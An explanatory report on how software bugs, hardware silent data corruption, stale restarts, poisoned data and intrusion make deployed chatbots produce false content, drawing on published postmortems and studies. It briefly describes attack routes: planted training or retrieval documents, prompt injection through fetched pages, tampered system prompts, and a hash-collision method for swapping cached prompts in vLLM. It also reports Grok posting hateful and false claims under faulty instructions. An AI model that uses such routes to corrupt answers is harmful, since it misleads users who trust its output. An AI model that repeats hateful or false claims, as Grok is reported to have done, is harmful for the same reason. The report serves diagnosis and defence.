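# How faults, poisoned data and intrusion make deployed generative AI produce false content

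## The parts of a deployed generative system and how each can make it say false things

Generative AI is software that produces new text, images, sound or video in response to a request. The best-known examples are chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. These run on large language models, programs that learn statistical patterns from very large collections of text and use those patterns to write. A deployed system, meaning one that the public can use, also has standing instructions from the company that runs it, a way to look things up, often a store of notes about each user, and the servers and software underneath. Any of these parts can break, or someone can tamper with it, and the system may then give users false answers.

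Language models also produce false statements, usually called hallucinations, when nothing in the system has broken. Telling these apart from false statements caused by faults, poisoned data or intrusion requires some knowledge of the system's parts. Even an easy question, such as "In which year did Apollo 11 land on the Moon?", passes through all of them. The correct answer is 1969.

### How text becomes weights

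A generative system's answers depend first on its training data, which the developer gathers long before anyone asks a question. In its classification of attacks on machine learning, NIST (2025), the US standards institute, says developers commonly scrape this data from many internet sources because models improve with more of it. It cites an estimate of 11 trillion tokens of training data for a model with 520 billion parameters. A token is a word or part of a word, the unit in which a language model reads and writes.

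In pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, the model receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. The training program then computes a penalty, the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. If the text runs "Apollo 11 landed on the Moon in" and the model gave "1969" a probability of 0.5, the penalty is about 0.69. At 0.99, it is about 0.01. The program slightly adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine how input turns into output, to lower the penalty, then moves on to the next stretch of text. Many documents give the year of the landing, and nearly all of them push the weights toward giving "1969" a higher probability.

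Wang, Pan and colleagues (2023) write in *A Survey on ChatGPT* that the model represents knowledge as parameters and does not store it explicitly. The file of weights contains no line that reads "Apollo 11: 1969", so an engineer who suspects damage cannot look up the entry and compare it with an encyclopedia.

Developers then train the model further on smaller, more selective datasets, such as sample answers that people wrote and comparisons in which people chose the better of two outputs. Attackers can exploit these later stages too. *LLM Hypnosis* (2025) describes an attack that uses user feedback to plant false knowledge that reaches all users.

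### The route of one question

When the user sends a question, software inserts it into a longer text. This text begins with the system prompt, which contains the operator's standing instructions ("You are a helpful assistant. Be concise."). If the product has a memory, notes from the user's earlier conversations may follow. If the system runs a search, retrieval adds documents from the web or a database, such as an encyclopedia article on the Apollo programme. The question usually comes near the end.

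All of this reaches the model as one sequence of tokens, with no separate channels for instructions and data. NIST traces many of these systems' security weaknesses to this design, which means a sentence in a fetched web page can work as a command.

The servers now pass the sequence through the weights, layer by layer, to compute a probability for every token in the vocabulary. When the system works properly, "1969" gets nearly all the probability, and the rest goes to tokens such as "July" or "1968". Sampling software then draws the next token at random according to these probabilities. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, which covers faults in the company's Claude models in 2025, explains a common refinement called top-p sampling. The software keeps the most likely tokens until their probabilities add up to a threshold (typically 0.99 or 0.999) and discards the rest.

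The model adds the chosen token to the text and runs the whole calculation again for the next one. One wrong token can therefore lead to more errors. Once "1968" is in the answer, every later token depends on it, and the model may well supply an explanation to match. But Anthropic says that Claude often recovers well from isolated mistakes.

The last step is output handling, in which software converts the tokens back into characters, may filter them, may cache a copy for reuse, and displays the answer. The system's runtime state consists of the prompts, caches, settings and loaded weights it holds in memory while running.

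| Part | What can corrupt it by accident | What can corrupt it on purpose | Users affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | Garbled or mislabelled files | Planted documents or feedback | Everyone who uses a model trained on the data, in any product |
| Weights | Flipped bits in memory, a damaged or wrong file | An altered file, or a model that its supplier rigged | Everyone whose requests reach that copy: one server's users, or all |
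| System prompt | A mistaken edit, an old version | An edit by an intruder or insider | Everyone who uses that product |
| Retrieval | A damaged or outdated index | Planted web pages or database entries | Anyone whose question brings up the bad document |
| Memory | A wrong note, or a note in the wrong account | A planted note | Usually one person, or a team with a shared memory |
| Sampling software | A faulty update or compiler bug | A tampered release | Anyone whose request reaches an affected server |
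| Output handling | A mix-up in the cache | A change to the answer before display | Anyone who receives the cached or altered answer |

The last column follows from how the parts connect, and real incidents can be messier. One of the faults in Anthropic's account sent some requests to the wrong type of server. At first it touched 0.8% of requests to one model, Claude Sonnet 4, and in the worst hour 16%. Yet about 30% of the people who used the company's coding tool in that period had at least one message go astray. A small share of requests can reach a large share of users, simply because each user sends many. (Anthropic counted misrouted requests and reported worse responses; it did not count false statements.)

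### Fault, error, failure and integrity

*Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, published in 2004 by Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, defines fault, error and failure for systems ranging from a single logic gate to a network with human operators. A fault is the cause of an error, such as a bug in an update. An error is the incorrect internal state that the fault produces, such as a wrong set of token probabilities in a server's memory. A failure occurs when the service that users receive departs from correct service, as when "1968" appears on the screen in answer to the Apollo question.

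A fault does not always lead to a failure. It can lie dormant for years until some combination of inputs activates it. An error can disappear when new data overwrites it, or sit in a part of the system's state that no answer depends on. If a damaged weight lowers the probability of "1969" from 0.99 to 0.97, almost every user still gets the right year.

Avižienis and colleagues also sort failures by how they appear to users. A failure is signalled if it comes with a warning, such as an error message, and unsignalled otherwise. It is consistent if all users see the same incorrect service and inconsistent if they see different things, in which case some may get correct service. If a tenth of the servers ran a faulty sampling program, the failures would be inconsistent and unsignalled, because most people would read 1969, a few would read 1968, and nobody would get a warning.

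Integrity, in the same vocabulary, is the "absence of improper system alterations", and corruption is the loss of integrity. For generative AI, integrity means that no unauthorised act or accident has changed the data, code or model.

This last definition is mainly what separates corruption from hallucination, since both count as failures. *A Survey on Failure Analysis and Fault Injection in AI Systems* (Yu, Tan and colleagues, 2024) applies the older definitions to AI and lists hallucination among the failures of an AI service, next to outages. That is correct, because the user gets a wrong answer whether the system is corrupted or hallucinating. But a hallucinating system has kept its integrity, because it is running exactly as its developers built it.

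### Why an intact model still produces falsehoods

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, give the clearest account of how this happens. They define hallucinations as plausible falsehoods and prove that pretraining tends to produce them even when the training data contains no mistakes. Their argument compares writing with a yes-or-no test. Take a mixture of statements, half valid and half wrong, and use the model as a judge: a statement passes if the model's probability for it exceeds 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of plausible wrong statements. Let err be the rate at which the model generates wrong statements and err_iiv the rate at which it misjudges them in the test. Then

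err ≥ 2 · err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

where |V| is the number of valid statements and δ measures how badly calibrated the model is. Both subtracted terms are usually small. So if a model cannot tell true from false on some class of facts, it will also generate falsehoods about them.

"Why Language Models Hallucinate" uses birthdays as its main example. No pattern connects a name with a date, and 364 of the 365 possible dates are wrong for any person. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data occur only once, a pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. Later training could in principle teach it to answer "I don't know", but most benchmarks reward guessing because they give that answer no credit.

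The same theory predicts few hallucinations about the Moon landing. Kalai and colleagues note that large models seldom err on facts that come up often, such as Einstein's birthday, and the year of Apollo 11 is surely another such fact. A wrong birthday for an obscure chemist is therefore hardly evidence of corruption, but a confident "1968" from a system that used to get the landing year right is a reason to suspect it. It isn't proof, because random sampling or an odd wording can also cause such an error.

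Hallucination is harder to distinguish from corruption in the training data. Large collections of text contain many honest mistakes, and models reproduce some of them. Kalai and colleagues treat this as a separate factor, "garbage in, garbage out", while *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) lists noisy, outdated or contradictory data among the factors that may contribute to hallucination. The definition of integrity gives a workable rule. If a developer meant to collect a web page and copied it faithfully, a mistake on that page leaves the integrity of the data intact, and the resulting falsehood counts as hallucination. If somebody planted the page to mislead the model, or a faulty program garbled it during collection, the data is corrupt. The two cases can produce identical output, so telling them apart requires a record of where the page came from (its provenance), which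 often doesn't exist.

### Who intended the falsehood

Research on AI and misinformation has mostly sorted falsehoods by a different criterion, the user's intent. Chen and Shu (2023), in *Can LLM-Generated Misinformation Be Detected?*, distinguish intentional generation, where a malicious user prompts a model for misinformation, from unintentional generation, where a normal user receives a hallucination. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Fake Artificial Intelligence Generated Contents (FAIGC)*, make nearly the same distinction between "AI-generated disinformation", which typically comes from users who deliberately steer a model towards false content, and "AI-generated misinformation", which comes from the limits of the models themselves, mainly hallucination, with no intent to deceive.

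Suppose an intruder changes the system prompt so that the model answers the Apollo question with 1968, and a schoolchild then asks it. The child did not want a false answer, so this is not intentional generation. The model's limits did not cause the error either, since it followed its instructions. Both schemes assume a sound system and look for the cause in the user or the model's limits, so neither has a clear place for a system that someone or something corrupted before an honest user queried it. The omission matters little for Chen and Shu's purpose, which was to find out how hard false text is to detect.

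Later work fills part of the gap. *Large Language Models in Misinformation Ecosystems* (Wei, Hu and colleagues, 2026) adds "victim" to the language model's roles of attacker and defender, but the victims it covers are systems for fact-checking and detecting misinformation, not ordinary chatbots answering ordinary questions. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) separates the misuse of generated content from attacks on the models that generate it. NIST comes closest to filling the gap with its category of "integrity violation", which covers any attack that forces a system to depart from its intended objectives and produce output that serves the attacker, whether the attacker controls training data, documents that the system reads, or the model's parameters.

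These accounts all describe attacks, however, and don't cover accidents. The definition of data poisoning in *AI Risk Atlas* (2025) also requires "an adversary or malicious insider", so it would exclude a dataset scrambled by a faulty script, even if the resulting answers were just as wrong. The older engineering vocabulary is still the better guide to accidents, because it puts malicious and nonmalicious faults in one scheme.

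Under that scheme, the phrase "deliberately incorrect", which people sometimes use of AI output, fits only when someone changed the system in order to make its output false. The intent belongs to that person. After an accidental fault, nobody intended the falsehood, however purposeful the answer may sound. Avižienis and colleagues add that a fault can be deliberate without being malicious. For example, an engineer may deliberately switch to a faster, approximate calculation. If it later yields wrong answers, the engineer made a bad choice but didn't intend the errors.

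### Broken output and plausible output

Corruption can make output visibly broken, with garbled characters, endless repetition or a sudden switch of language. It can also produce text that is fluent, well organised and false. Nothing in the wording of "Apollo 11 landed on the Moon in 1968", for example, shows that the year should be 1969.

The best direct evidence that one kind of damage can produce both gibberish and coherent wrong answers comes from *Understanding LLM Hallucinations Caused by Soft Errors* (Wen, Ma and colleagues, 2026). They flipped random bits in the weights of several small language models, as failing memory might, and sorted the bad answers into four types: meaningless tokens, drift between languages, answers that stop too early, and coherent text with faulty logic. With few flipped bits, coherent but faulty answers were the most common, and these are the hardest to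 notice. With more, the models collapsed into meaningless tokens, gradually on mathematics problems and abruptly on programming tasks. Wen, Ma and colleagues call all of this hallucination, but this report calls it corruption, since a simulated hardware fault changed the weights. They tested reasoning and code, so the study gives no rate for factual errors such as wrong dates.

Readers are a weak safeguard against false output that sounds plausible. Chen and Shu asked ten people to judge whether news items were factual by reading alone. The participants caught 40.7% of the false items written by humans but only 9.6% of those hallucinated by ChatGPT. The sample is small and the model, GPT-3.5, is long out of date. However, newer models write more fluently, and there is little reason to expect readers to do better with them.

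Automatic checks have the same difficulty. One fault at Anthropic put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions, and the company later added a test for unexpected characters. Another fault made the sampling software occasionally drop the most probable token. If that happened on the Apollo question, the next candidate might be "1968", and a test for unexpected characters would miss it.

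## Software faults, faulty updates and restarts

Operators often change their serving software, which runs a model's weights and picks its output tokens, mostly to make it faster or cheaper. A bug in this software can spoil a model's answers even when its weights are sound.

In the best-known early case, ChatGPT began writing obvious gibberish on 20 February 2024. Entrepreneur's *ChatGPT Has Been Losing Its Mind* (2024) quotes a reply that asked whether it would "glad your clicklies to grape-turn-tooth" and then repeated "Happy listening!" without stopping. Gizmodo, citing the company's status page, reported that the trouble lasted from at least 6:40 that evening, New York time, until 11:14 the next morning. OpenAI (2024) traced it to an optimisation that caused the programs that do the model's arithmetic to give incorrect results on some configurations of graphics processors. As a result,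 the model chose slightly wrong numbers for its tokens. Neighbouring numbers in a model's vocabulary usually stand for unrelated words, so even a slight numerical error can turn a sentence into nonsense.

### Three overlapping faults at Anthropic

The three faults that degraded Claude in August and September 2025 were harder to see. All three were in the infrastructure that runs Claude on Amazon's, Nvidia's and Google's processors. Anthropic aims for the same quality on all three companies' processors, so engineers have to check every change on each.

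One was a routing error. Anthropic had set up separate servers for an upcoming version of Claude Sonnet 4 that could take in a million tokens at once. From 5 August, some short requests were sent to those servers by mistake and got worse answers. The share of misrouted requests stayed at 0.8% until 29 August, when a routine change to load balancing (the spreading of requests across servers) unintentionally misrouted many more. The share peaked at 16% two days later. Routing was also "sticky", meaning that a conversation that started on the wrong kind of server tended to stay there, so one user could get poor answers repeatedly while another noticed nothing. The share was much lower for customers who reached Claude through other companies' clouds, peaking at 0.18% on Amazon's Bedrock and staying below 0.0004% on Google's Vertex AI. Anthropic doesn't explain why the long-context servers handled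 short requests badly, and it gives no examples of the bad answers.

On 25 August Anthropic also deployed a faulty configuration to its servers with Google processors. A performance optimisation then occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should almost never appear. An English speaker might find a Thai greeting in the middle of an answer, and a programmer might get code with obvious syntax errors. Willison's *Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 degraded quality* quotes an earlier company notice with matching dates, which described 56.5 hours when Claude Opus 4.1 gave some users malformed responses or "lower intelligence". Sonnet 4 had the problem until 2 September, when Anthropic restored the earlier configuration. The symptoms in the postmortem are all easy to spot, perhaps partly because those are the ones people report. The same fault could presumably also have produced a wrong digit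 or surname, which few users would have recognised as a fault.

A compiler translates engineers' code into instructions for a processor. The compiler bug goes back to at least December 2024, when Anthropic noticed that its software sometimes dropped the most probable token when the temperature, a setting that controls randomness, was zero. At zero, the software should always choose the most probable token. The error came from rounding, because the model computed probabilities in a 16-bit format but the compiler converted some steps to a more precise 32-bit format, in which they ran faster. For example, probabilities of 0.4510 and 0.4505 both round to about 0.4512 in the 16-bit format, so a 16-bit step cannot rank the two tokens, but a 32-bit step can. When different steps ranked different tokens highest, the software sometimes dropped the most probable one. Anthropic added a workaround.

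On 26 August 2025 engineers deployed a fix for the rounding problem and removed the workaround, which had also been hiding a deeper bug. To save time, the software used an approximate method to find the most probable tokens. The method was supposed to be inaccurate only for the least likely tokens, but for certain batch sizes and model configurations it returned completely wrong results. Whether it did so depended on unrelated factors, such as which operations had run just before or whether an engineer had switched on debugging tools, so the same prompt could succeed once and fail the next time.

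Anthropic confirmed that the bug affected Claude Haiku 3.5 and thinks it may also have affected Opus 3 and some requests to Sonnet 4. From 4 September, it withdrew the change one model at a time and switched to an exact method, which was slightly slower. Anthropic's status notice of 9 September, *Model output quality* (2025), told users which models and dates were affected, but the individual answers had carried no warning. In the terms of Avižienis and colleagues, these failures were unsignalled and inconsistent.

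### What the loss of one token does

Suppose that after the words "Apollo 11 landed on the Moon in" a model gives "1969" a probability of 0.90, "1968" 0.06 and "1970" 0.04. (For simplicity, each year counts as one token.) With a top-p threshold of 0.99, working software keeps all three candidates, and the user reads the right year nine times in ten. If a fault removes "1969", the other two add up to only 0.10, and the software rescales them so that they add up to 1:

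0.06 / 0.10 = 0.60 for "1968", and 0.04 / 0.10 = 0.40 for "1970".

The answer is now fluent and always wrong. It says 1968 six times in ten and 1970 the other four.

More generally, if the correct token has probability p and the fault affects a fraction f of draws, the chance of a wrong year rises from 1 − p to 1 − p + fp. With p = 0.90 and f = 0.01, that chance rises from 10% to 10.9%. An engineer who watched only the average accuracy could easily mistake the increase for noise.

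The damage also depends on what the sentence is about. If the model gave the correct year, "1969", a probability of 0.999, losing that option would rule out a nearly certain correct answer. If the model had spread its probability over hundreds of dates for an obscure chemist's birthday, losing the top one would hardly matter, because most of the candidates were wrong anyway. This kind of fault therefore does most harm on well-known facts, where Kalai and colleagues expect an intact model to make few mistakes. It does little harm where several words would serve equally well, such as "landed" and "touched down", and more where the sentence needs a particular digit, a name or the word "not".

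This arithmetic shows how the compiler bug could produce a falsehood, but not how often it did.

### Plausible errors in open serving software

Bugs in open-source serving software are often recorded publicly, and the records sometimes include the wrong answers. Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied vLLM and SGLang, two of the most popular serving programs, in *EKKA*. They searched the projects' bug reports for words such as "accuracy", "inconsistent" and "garbage", checked the results by hand, and analysed 70 resolved cases in which the software kept running without an error message while its output got worse. The most common symptom, in 43.8% of cases, was text that looked valid but scored lower on standard tests. The rest included gibberish, endless repetition, malformed data and results that varied between configurations.

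One case described by Gu and colleagues involves Gemma 3, an open model from Google. Some of its layers are designed to use only a recent stretch of the text, but vLLM wrongly applied that limit to every layer. Gu and colleagues gave the same word problem to the faulty version and to a correct reference program. A customer orders two sandwiches at $7.50, two bags of chips at $1.50 and two cookies at $1.00, with a 20% delivery fee and a $5 tip. Both programs correctly calculated $15, $3 and $2 for the items. The reference program added these to get $20 and gave a total of $29. The faulty one wrote that the food cost 15 + 15 + 15 = 45 and gave a total of $100, although even its wrong subtotal should have led to $59. The two answers have the same layout and tone, so a reader who skipped the arithmetic would have no reason to prefer one. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible continuations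 for everyday scenes, the bug reduced the model's accuracy by nearly 30%. Developers spent months on wrong diagnoses before they found the bug.

These faults can come from almost any part of the software. Gu and colleagues found 30.6% of the causes in the general machinery of the serving program, 25.5% in the code that describes a particular model and 24.5% in the low-level routines for the processor. The remaining 19.4% were accumulated rounding errors, not mistakes in the logic. Gemma 3 did worse on school mathematics just because vLLM left out the marker that should open every text. Such bugs also affect image generators. A wrong scaling step in SGLang made Qwen Image draw garbled lettering in its pictures.

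### Updates that change what the model reads

An update can also cause false output while every calculation runs correctly, by changing the text that the model receives along with the question.

In July 2025 Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". It also falsely suggested that people with Jewish surnames were more likely to spread hate online, according to an AFP report published by ARY News, *xAI apologizes for Grok's offensive posts* (2025). xAI said that an update to software on which Grok depended brought back a set of retired instructions at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July, according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025). The instructions stayed live for 16 hours.

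xAI's engineers then experimented with the instructions to find the lines responsible. One told Grok not to be afraid of offending people who are politically correct. Others told it to reflect the tone and context of the post it was answering, and to reply "just like a human". Under these orders, xAI said, Grok put agreement with earlier posts in a thread ahead of responding responsibly, and so reinforced whatever hate speech users had already written. This is a credible route to falsehood. A model with instructions to match the context will tend to repeat the context's errors.

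Whether it was the whole cause is less clear. Czopek (2025), in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, written for the fact-checking site PolitiFact before xAI's explanation came out, pointed to a change that xAI had made openly over the 4 July weekend. The new public instructions told Grok to "not shy away" from politically incorrect claims. Czopek also thought that Grok's training and the material it draws on had probably contributed. The explanations are compatible, and several causes may have worked together, but only xAI's own word supports the accidental part of the story. If the retired instructions were the main cause, the incident is the clearest public example of an old copy changing a system's answers. If the weekend change was, xAI chose the instruction and misjudged its effects. (Neither resembles the episode of May 2025, when someone altered Grok's prompt without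 authorisation.)

*An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, a more recent postmortem from Anthropic, describes three changes that made the company's programming assistant worse in March and April 2026. The model's weights again stayed the same. On 4 March Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning the model did before answering, because long pauses made the program seem frozen. On 16 April it added an instruction to keep final responses to 100 words unless the task needed more, and remarks between steps to 25. Later tests on a wider set of evaluations linked prompt changes of this sort to a 3% drop on one evaluation. Anthropic made both changes deliberately and later reversed them. They resemble the faults that Avižienis and colleagues class as deliberate but nonmalicious.

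The remaining change, made on 26 March, contained a bug. Claude's reasoning normally stays in the conversation so that the model can see why it made earlier edits. To save computing costs, Anthropic meant to clear old reasoning once when a user came back to a session after more than an hour. Instead, the software cleared it at every turn for the rest of that session. Claude kept editing code with less and less record of why it had made its previous choices, and users saw it forget things, repeat itself and make odd choices of tools. The bug lasted until 10 April.

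Fortune (2026) reported cancelled subscriptions and quoted an executive at the chipmaker AMD who called the tool "unusable for complex engineering tasks". These complaints are about poor work more than false statements, but a model that has lost its earlier reasoning could easily give a fluent but wrong account of why it changed a file.

### Mix-ups in the cache

Serving software also saves work through prefix caching. When many requests begin with the same text, such as a long system prompt, the software can process that text once and store the intermediate results for reuse. To recognise text it has already processed, the software computes a hash, a short fingerprint of the text, and looks for a stored entry with the same hash.

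The method is safe only if different texts get different fingerprints. NVD's *CVE-2025-25183 Detail*, an entry in the US government's vulnerability database, describes a weakness in how vLLM computed them. vLLM used Python's built-in, general-purpose hash function, and from Python 3.12 one input to the calculation became a predictable constant. Someone who knew which prompts were in use could therefore construct a different text with the same fingerprint and submit it first. When the real prompt arrived, vLLM would reuse the numbers from the planted text, and the model would continue as if the user had sent that text. For example, a question about an encyclopedia article on Apollo 11 might be answered from a different article, and the visible conversation would show no sign of the swap.

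This is very unlikely to happen by accident. Python's fingerprints are normally 64 bits long, so if they were evenly spread, a cache of a million entries would have about a one in 37 million chance of containing any matching pair. A deliberate attack is possible but awkward. OSV's *CVE-2025-25183* (2025), another vulnerability listing, rates the severity at 2.6 out of 10, and MITRE's *CVE-2025-25183* (2025) includes an assessment in which the US cybersecurity agency CISA recorded no exploitation. The developers fixed the flaw in version 0.7.2. According to Red Hat's *CVE-2025-25183*, the best protection is a hash less prone to such matches, such as SHA-256.

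Ordinary bugs in cache handling are better documented. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A First Look at Bugs in LLM Inference Engines*, found 11 cases of incorrect cache management among 929 bugs in five serving programs. In one, Llama.cpp shifted stored entries incorrectly. They also found a Llama.cpp bug in which separate requests shared a variable in the sampling code, so one request could affect another's token choices.

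### What a restart reloads

A restart wipes a server's runtime state and rebuilds it from stored copies. Operators restart servers routinely, to install updates or replace failed machines, and usually it does good, because an error that exists only in memory disappears when a sound copy replaces it. Chen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services*, who examined serious incidents at Microsoft, list restarting or rebuilding a component as the remedy in 3.1% of them. The danger is that the stored copy may be old or incomplete, or may not fit the other parts. (Restarting a training run from a checkpoint is a separate matter, because it can change the weights themselves.)

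The weights are the largest thing a server has to reload. If it loads an old file, users get an earlier model, whose answers may be well written but out of date. Yu and colleagues list outdated models among the common faults of deployment, along with wrong file paths that keep models or data from loading properly. A partial load doesn't always stop the server. Gu and colleagues include a case in which SGLang split a Qwen model across two groups of processors and never loaded the final layer's weights on the second group. That layer turns the model's internal numbers into a score for each token. The server kept running and gave incorrect results.

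The model file itself may also be bad. Conversion tools adapt a model for a particular serving program, and Liu and colleagues found eight bugs in which these tools gave no warning when they wrote files that seemed complete but were wrong. In one case, the input file was already broken. Restarting a server that uses such a file would not help, because it would load the same damage each time.

A model's settings have to match its weights. In one bug that Liu and colleagues describe, engineers converted a model at 8-bit precision but ran it in an engine set to a 16-bit format, and it produced incorrect tokens. A mismatch between the weights and the vocabulary table, which links each token to its number, would be far more obvious because almost every number would stand for the wrong token.

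An old system prompt would be harder to notice. In xAI's account, an update brought back the retired instructions, but a restart that loaded an outdated prompt file would have the same effect. The resulting errors could also be mundane. If the old prompt gives last March as the current date, the model may tell users that an event in April hasn't happened yet.

Search indexes can also be out of date after a restart. A server that restarts with last month's index will retrieve last month's documents, and the model may summarise them faithfully and still be wrong. Caches are usually harmless, since most start empty and only slow the first answers. But a cache saved on disk could cause errors if the operator changed the model in the meantime, because values computed with the old weights are not reliable with the new ones.

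Most of this is inferred from how the parts work. There seems to be no documented case in which a restart alone made a public system produce false content. The closest cases each involved a software bug. Anthropic's 2026 bug appeared when users resumed idle sessions, but new code caused it and the server had not restarted. Chen and colleagues describe a case in which faulty code ignored an error during deployment, leaving an invalid model to answer requests. SGLang's missing layer came from a bug that any start in that configuration would have triggered.

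Rolling back to earlier software, which normally means restarting servers, has also caused publicly reported failures, though these were visible to users. On 17 June 2024, OpenAI rolled back ChatGPT after a problem with its serving software. OpenAI reports in *Elevated errors on ChatGPT* (2024) that the rollback met unexpected trouble in another part of the infrastructure, that most requests failed at one point, and that a bug gave users empty responses.

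The lack of cases is weak evidence that restarts are safe. Companies rarely publish postmortems, and an engineer who finds an old prompt on a restarted server would probably record it as a configuration error.

### How often the result is a plausible falsehood

Chen and colleagues offer the broadest view of what goes wrong in a commercial service. They used Microsoft's internal records from June 2020 to February 2024, which contained hundreds of thousands of incidents related to generative AI. For the detailed analysis they kept only high-severity incidents with a full account of the cause, and excluded false alarms. Two of the researchers classified the remaining incidents by hand, developing the categories on 40% of the cases, checking them on another 20% and applying them to the rest. Their agreement on symptoms was very high, with a Cohen's kappa (agreement corrected for chance) of 0.921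 out of a maximum of 1. They counted each incident only under its main symptom. The researchers withheld the number of incidents because of company policy, so readers can't calculate margins of error.

Invalid inference, in which the service returns a bad result without an error, made up 14.5% of the incidents. Slow or unavailable services accounted for 49.8%, and failures to deploy models or resources for 35.7%. The 14.5% includes the 3.8% of incidents in which a content filter malfunctioned, either blocking harmless text or letting harmful text through. The other 10.7% covers all kinds of poor output. Some of it was plainly broken, such as the gibberish that faulty graphics processors produced. Chen and colleagues also count hallucinations and irrelevant replies as invalid results, so some of these systems may have been working as built. The share of serious incidents in which corruption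 led to plausible falsehoods was therefore probably well below 10.7%.

A newer Microsoft study, *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (Ranganathan, Zhang and Wu, 2025), had similar results. It covered 156 high-severity incidents from April to June 2025. About 74% appeared as HTTP 500, the standard code for an internal server error, and nearly all the rest as timeouts or other error codes. One category in the study includes invalid weights and invalid output, but in the typical serious incident customers got an error message. OpenAI's *Elevated errors for ChatGPT* (2025) describes a public example from 19 February 2025, when a misconfigured experiment overloaded the servers and many users got blank responses for about an hour and a half.

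Bug reports give a closer look at the output itself. Of the 929 bugs that Liu and colleagues classified, 65% caused crashes and 13% unexpected output. They examined 102 bugs that produced wrong tokens and recorded what had given each one away:

| What was wrong with the text | Bugs |
|---|---|
| Garbled characters | 37 |
| Meaningless content | 20 |
| Different output from another engine or setting, with randomness off | 17 |
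| Far too short, or never ending | 15 |
| Endless repetition | 13 |

In 85 of the 102 bugs with wrong tokens, a reader could probably have seen that something was wrong. The other 17, under 2% of all the bugs, were found through a comparison, and any plausible errors are most likely to be among them.

Gu and colleagues' figure of 43.8% is much higher mainly because they left out crashes and searched for complaints about quality, including lower test scores. Together, the two studies suggest that plausible errors make up between about a sixth and a little under half of the reported software bugs that change a model's text, and a very small part of software bugs overall. Neither study counted answers, and a rare bug on a busy server can do more harm than a dozen common bugs in software that nobody deploys. A lower test score can also reflect bad reasoning or bad formatting as well as false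 facts.

The true share is probably higher than the reported one, because users must have believed some plausible errors and so not reported them. Crashes trigger alarms and people post gibberish on social media, but most readers have no reason to question a wrong year in a well-written paragraph. Chen and colleagues found that people, rather than automatic monitors, reported 38.3% of the generative AI incidents at Microsoft, compared with 13.7% for its other cloud services, and that users were often the ones who noticed invalid results.

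## Hardware errors that change a model's numbers

Correct software still gives wrong answers if the chip it runs on miscalculates. Most hardware faults are easy to notice because the machine crashes or reports an error. In silent data corruption, the hardware returns a wrong result without reporting an error, and the software continues to use that result.

### Where silent errors come from

*LLM-PRISM* (Tyagi, Hukerikar and colleagues, 2026) lists three origins of lasting faults in chips: manufacturing defects that tests missed, weak spots that fail early in use, and wear. Radiation can also briefly flip a bit, but *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* (Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao, 2026) describes such errors as comparatively rare on Earth.

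Wear seems to be a major factor in hardware errors. *SDCs in the Wild* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined 23 defective graphics processors (GPUs) from the clusters where the Chinese company ByteDance trains its models. Only 25% of the faults showed up in tests before deployment, while 40% appeared after about a year of use. GPUs that had started to make errors usually made more of them over time.

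Data-centre GPUs have error-correcting memory, which stores extra bits alongside the data. The common type repairs one flipped bit and detects two, but three or more can go undetected. It also protects only what is in memory. If an arithmetic unit adds two numbers wrongly, the memory stores the wrong sum without flagging an error. On ByteDance's defective GPUs, the error-correction counts, temperatures and clock speeds all looked normal. Chen, Tan and colleagues point out in *Bit-Flip Error Resilience in LLMs* that old or cheap hardware often has no error correction at all.

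Silent errors are very rare on any one chip. Meta attributed six interruptions to them during 54 days of training its Llama 3 model, according to Ma, Pei and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training*. The run used about 16,000 GPUs, which gives

16,000 × 54 / 6 = 144,000 GPU-days per interruption.

At that rate, a single GPU would have one error about every 400 years, and a cluster of 100,000 would have one every day and a half. The true rate is presumably higher, since Meta could count only the errors it noticed and traced. Google estimated one error every week or two while training Gemini. The GPUs in a cluster pool their results at every training step, so a single bad chip can affect the whole model.

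### What one flipped bit does

Many models use a 16-bit number format called bf16. It has one bit for the sign, eight for an exponent E and seven for a fraction F, and an ordinary number has the value

± 2^(E − 127) × (1 + F/128).

For 1.0, E is 127 and F is 0. Flipping the lowest fraction bit makes F equal to 1, so the number becomes 1 + 1/128 = 1.0078125, a change of less than 1%. For 0.5, E is 126, or 01111110 in binary. Flipping the top exponent bit adds 128, so E becomes 254 and the number becomes 2^127, about 1.7 × 10^38.

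The same flip can also shrink a number. The top exponent bit of 8.0 is already 1, and flipping it leaves about 2 × 10^−38, which is practically zero. But most of a model's weights are smaller than 2, so their top exponent bit is 0 and the flip makes them enormous. In the older fp16 format, which has only five exponent bits, the same flip turns 0.5 into 32,768.

Real faults seem to corrupt the exponent less often than the fraction. In *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption*, Tung, Huang and colleagues (2026) simulated a data-centre GPU down to its logic gates. They fixed one point in the circuit at a time to 0 or 1 while the GPU ran 63 small test programs. The simulations took more than three million hours of simulator time and produced about 25,000 cases of silent corruption, containing 600 million wrong values. Only 1.01% of these values were infinite or "not a number" (NaN), the special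 codes that software most often checks for. About half were zeros, often because a fault in the control circuits had stopped a calculation and left the memory in its initial state. The rest were ordinary-looking wrong numbers. Fewer than 40% of those had just one flipped bit, and the exponent bits were the least affected.

So the jump to 10^38 is the most damaging case but probably not the typical one. Most of the experiments below flip a few bits at random, so they test huge errors too often and blocks of zeros hardly at all. The simulation also has limits. Its test programs were not language models, and on a busy server, memory that a failed calculation never overwrote might hold old results instead of zeros.

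### How errors get into the weights

During training, an error in one calculation can carry over into later ones. At each step, the model makes its predictions (the forward pass). The program then works backwards (the backward pass) to find the gradient, which determines how far and in which direction to move each weight. A wrong gradient produces wrong weights, and every later step builds on them.

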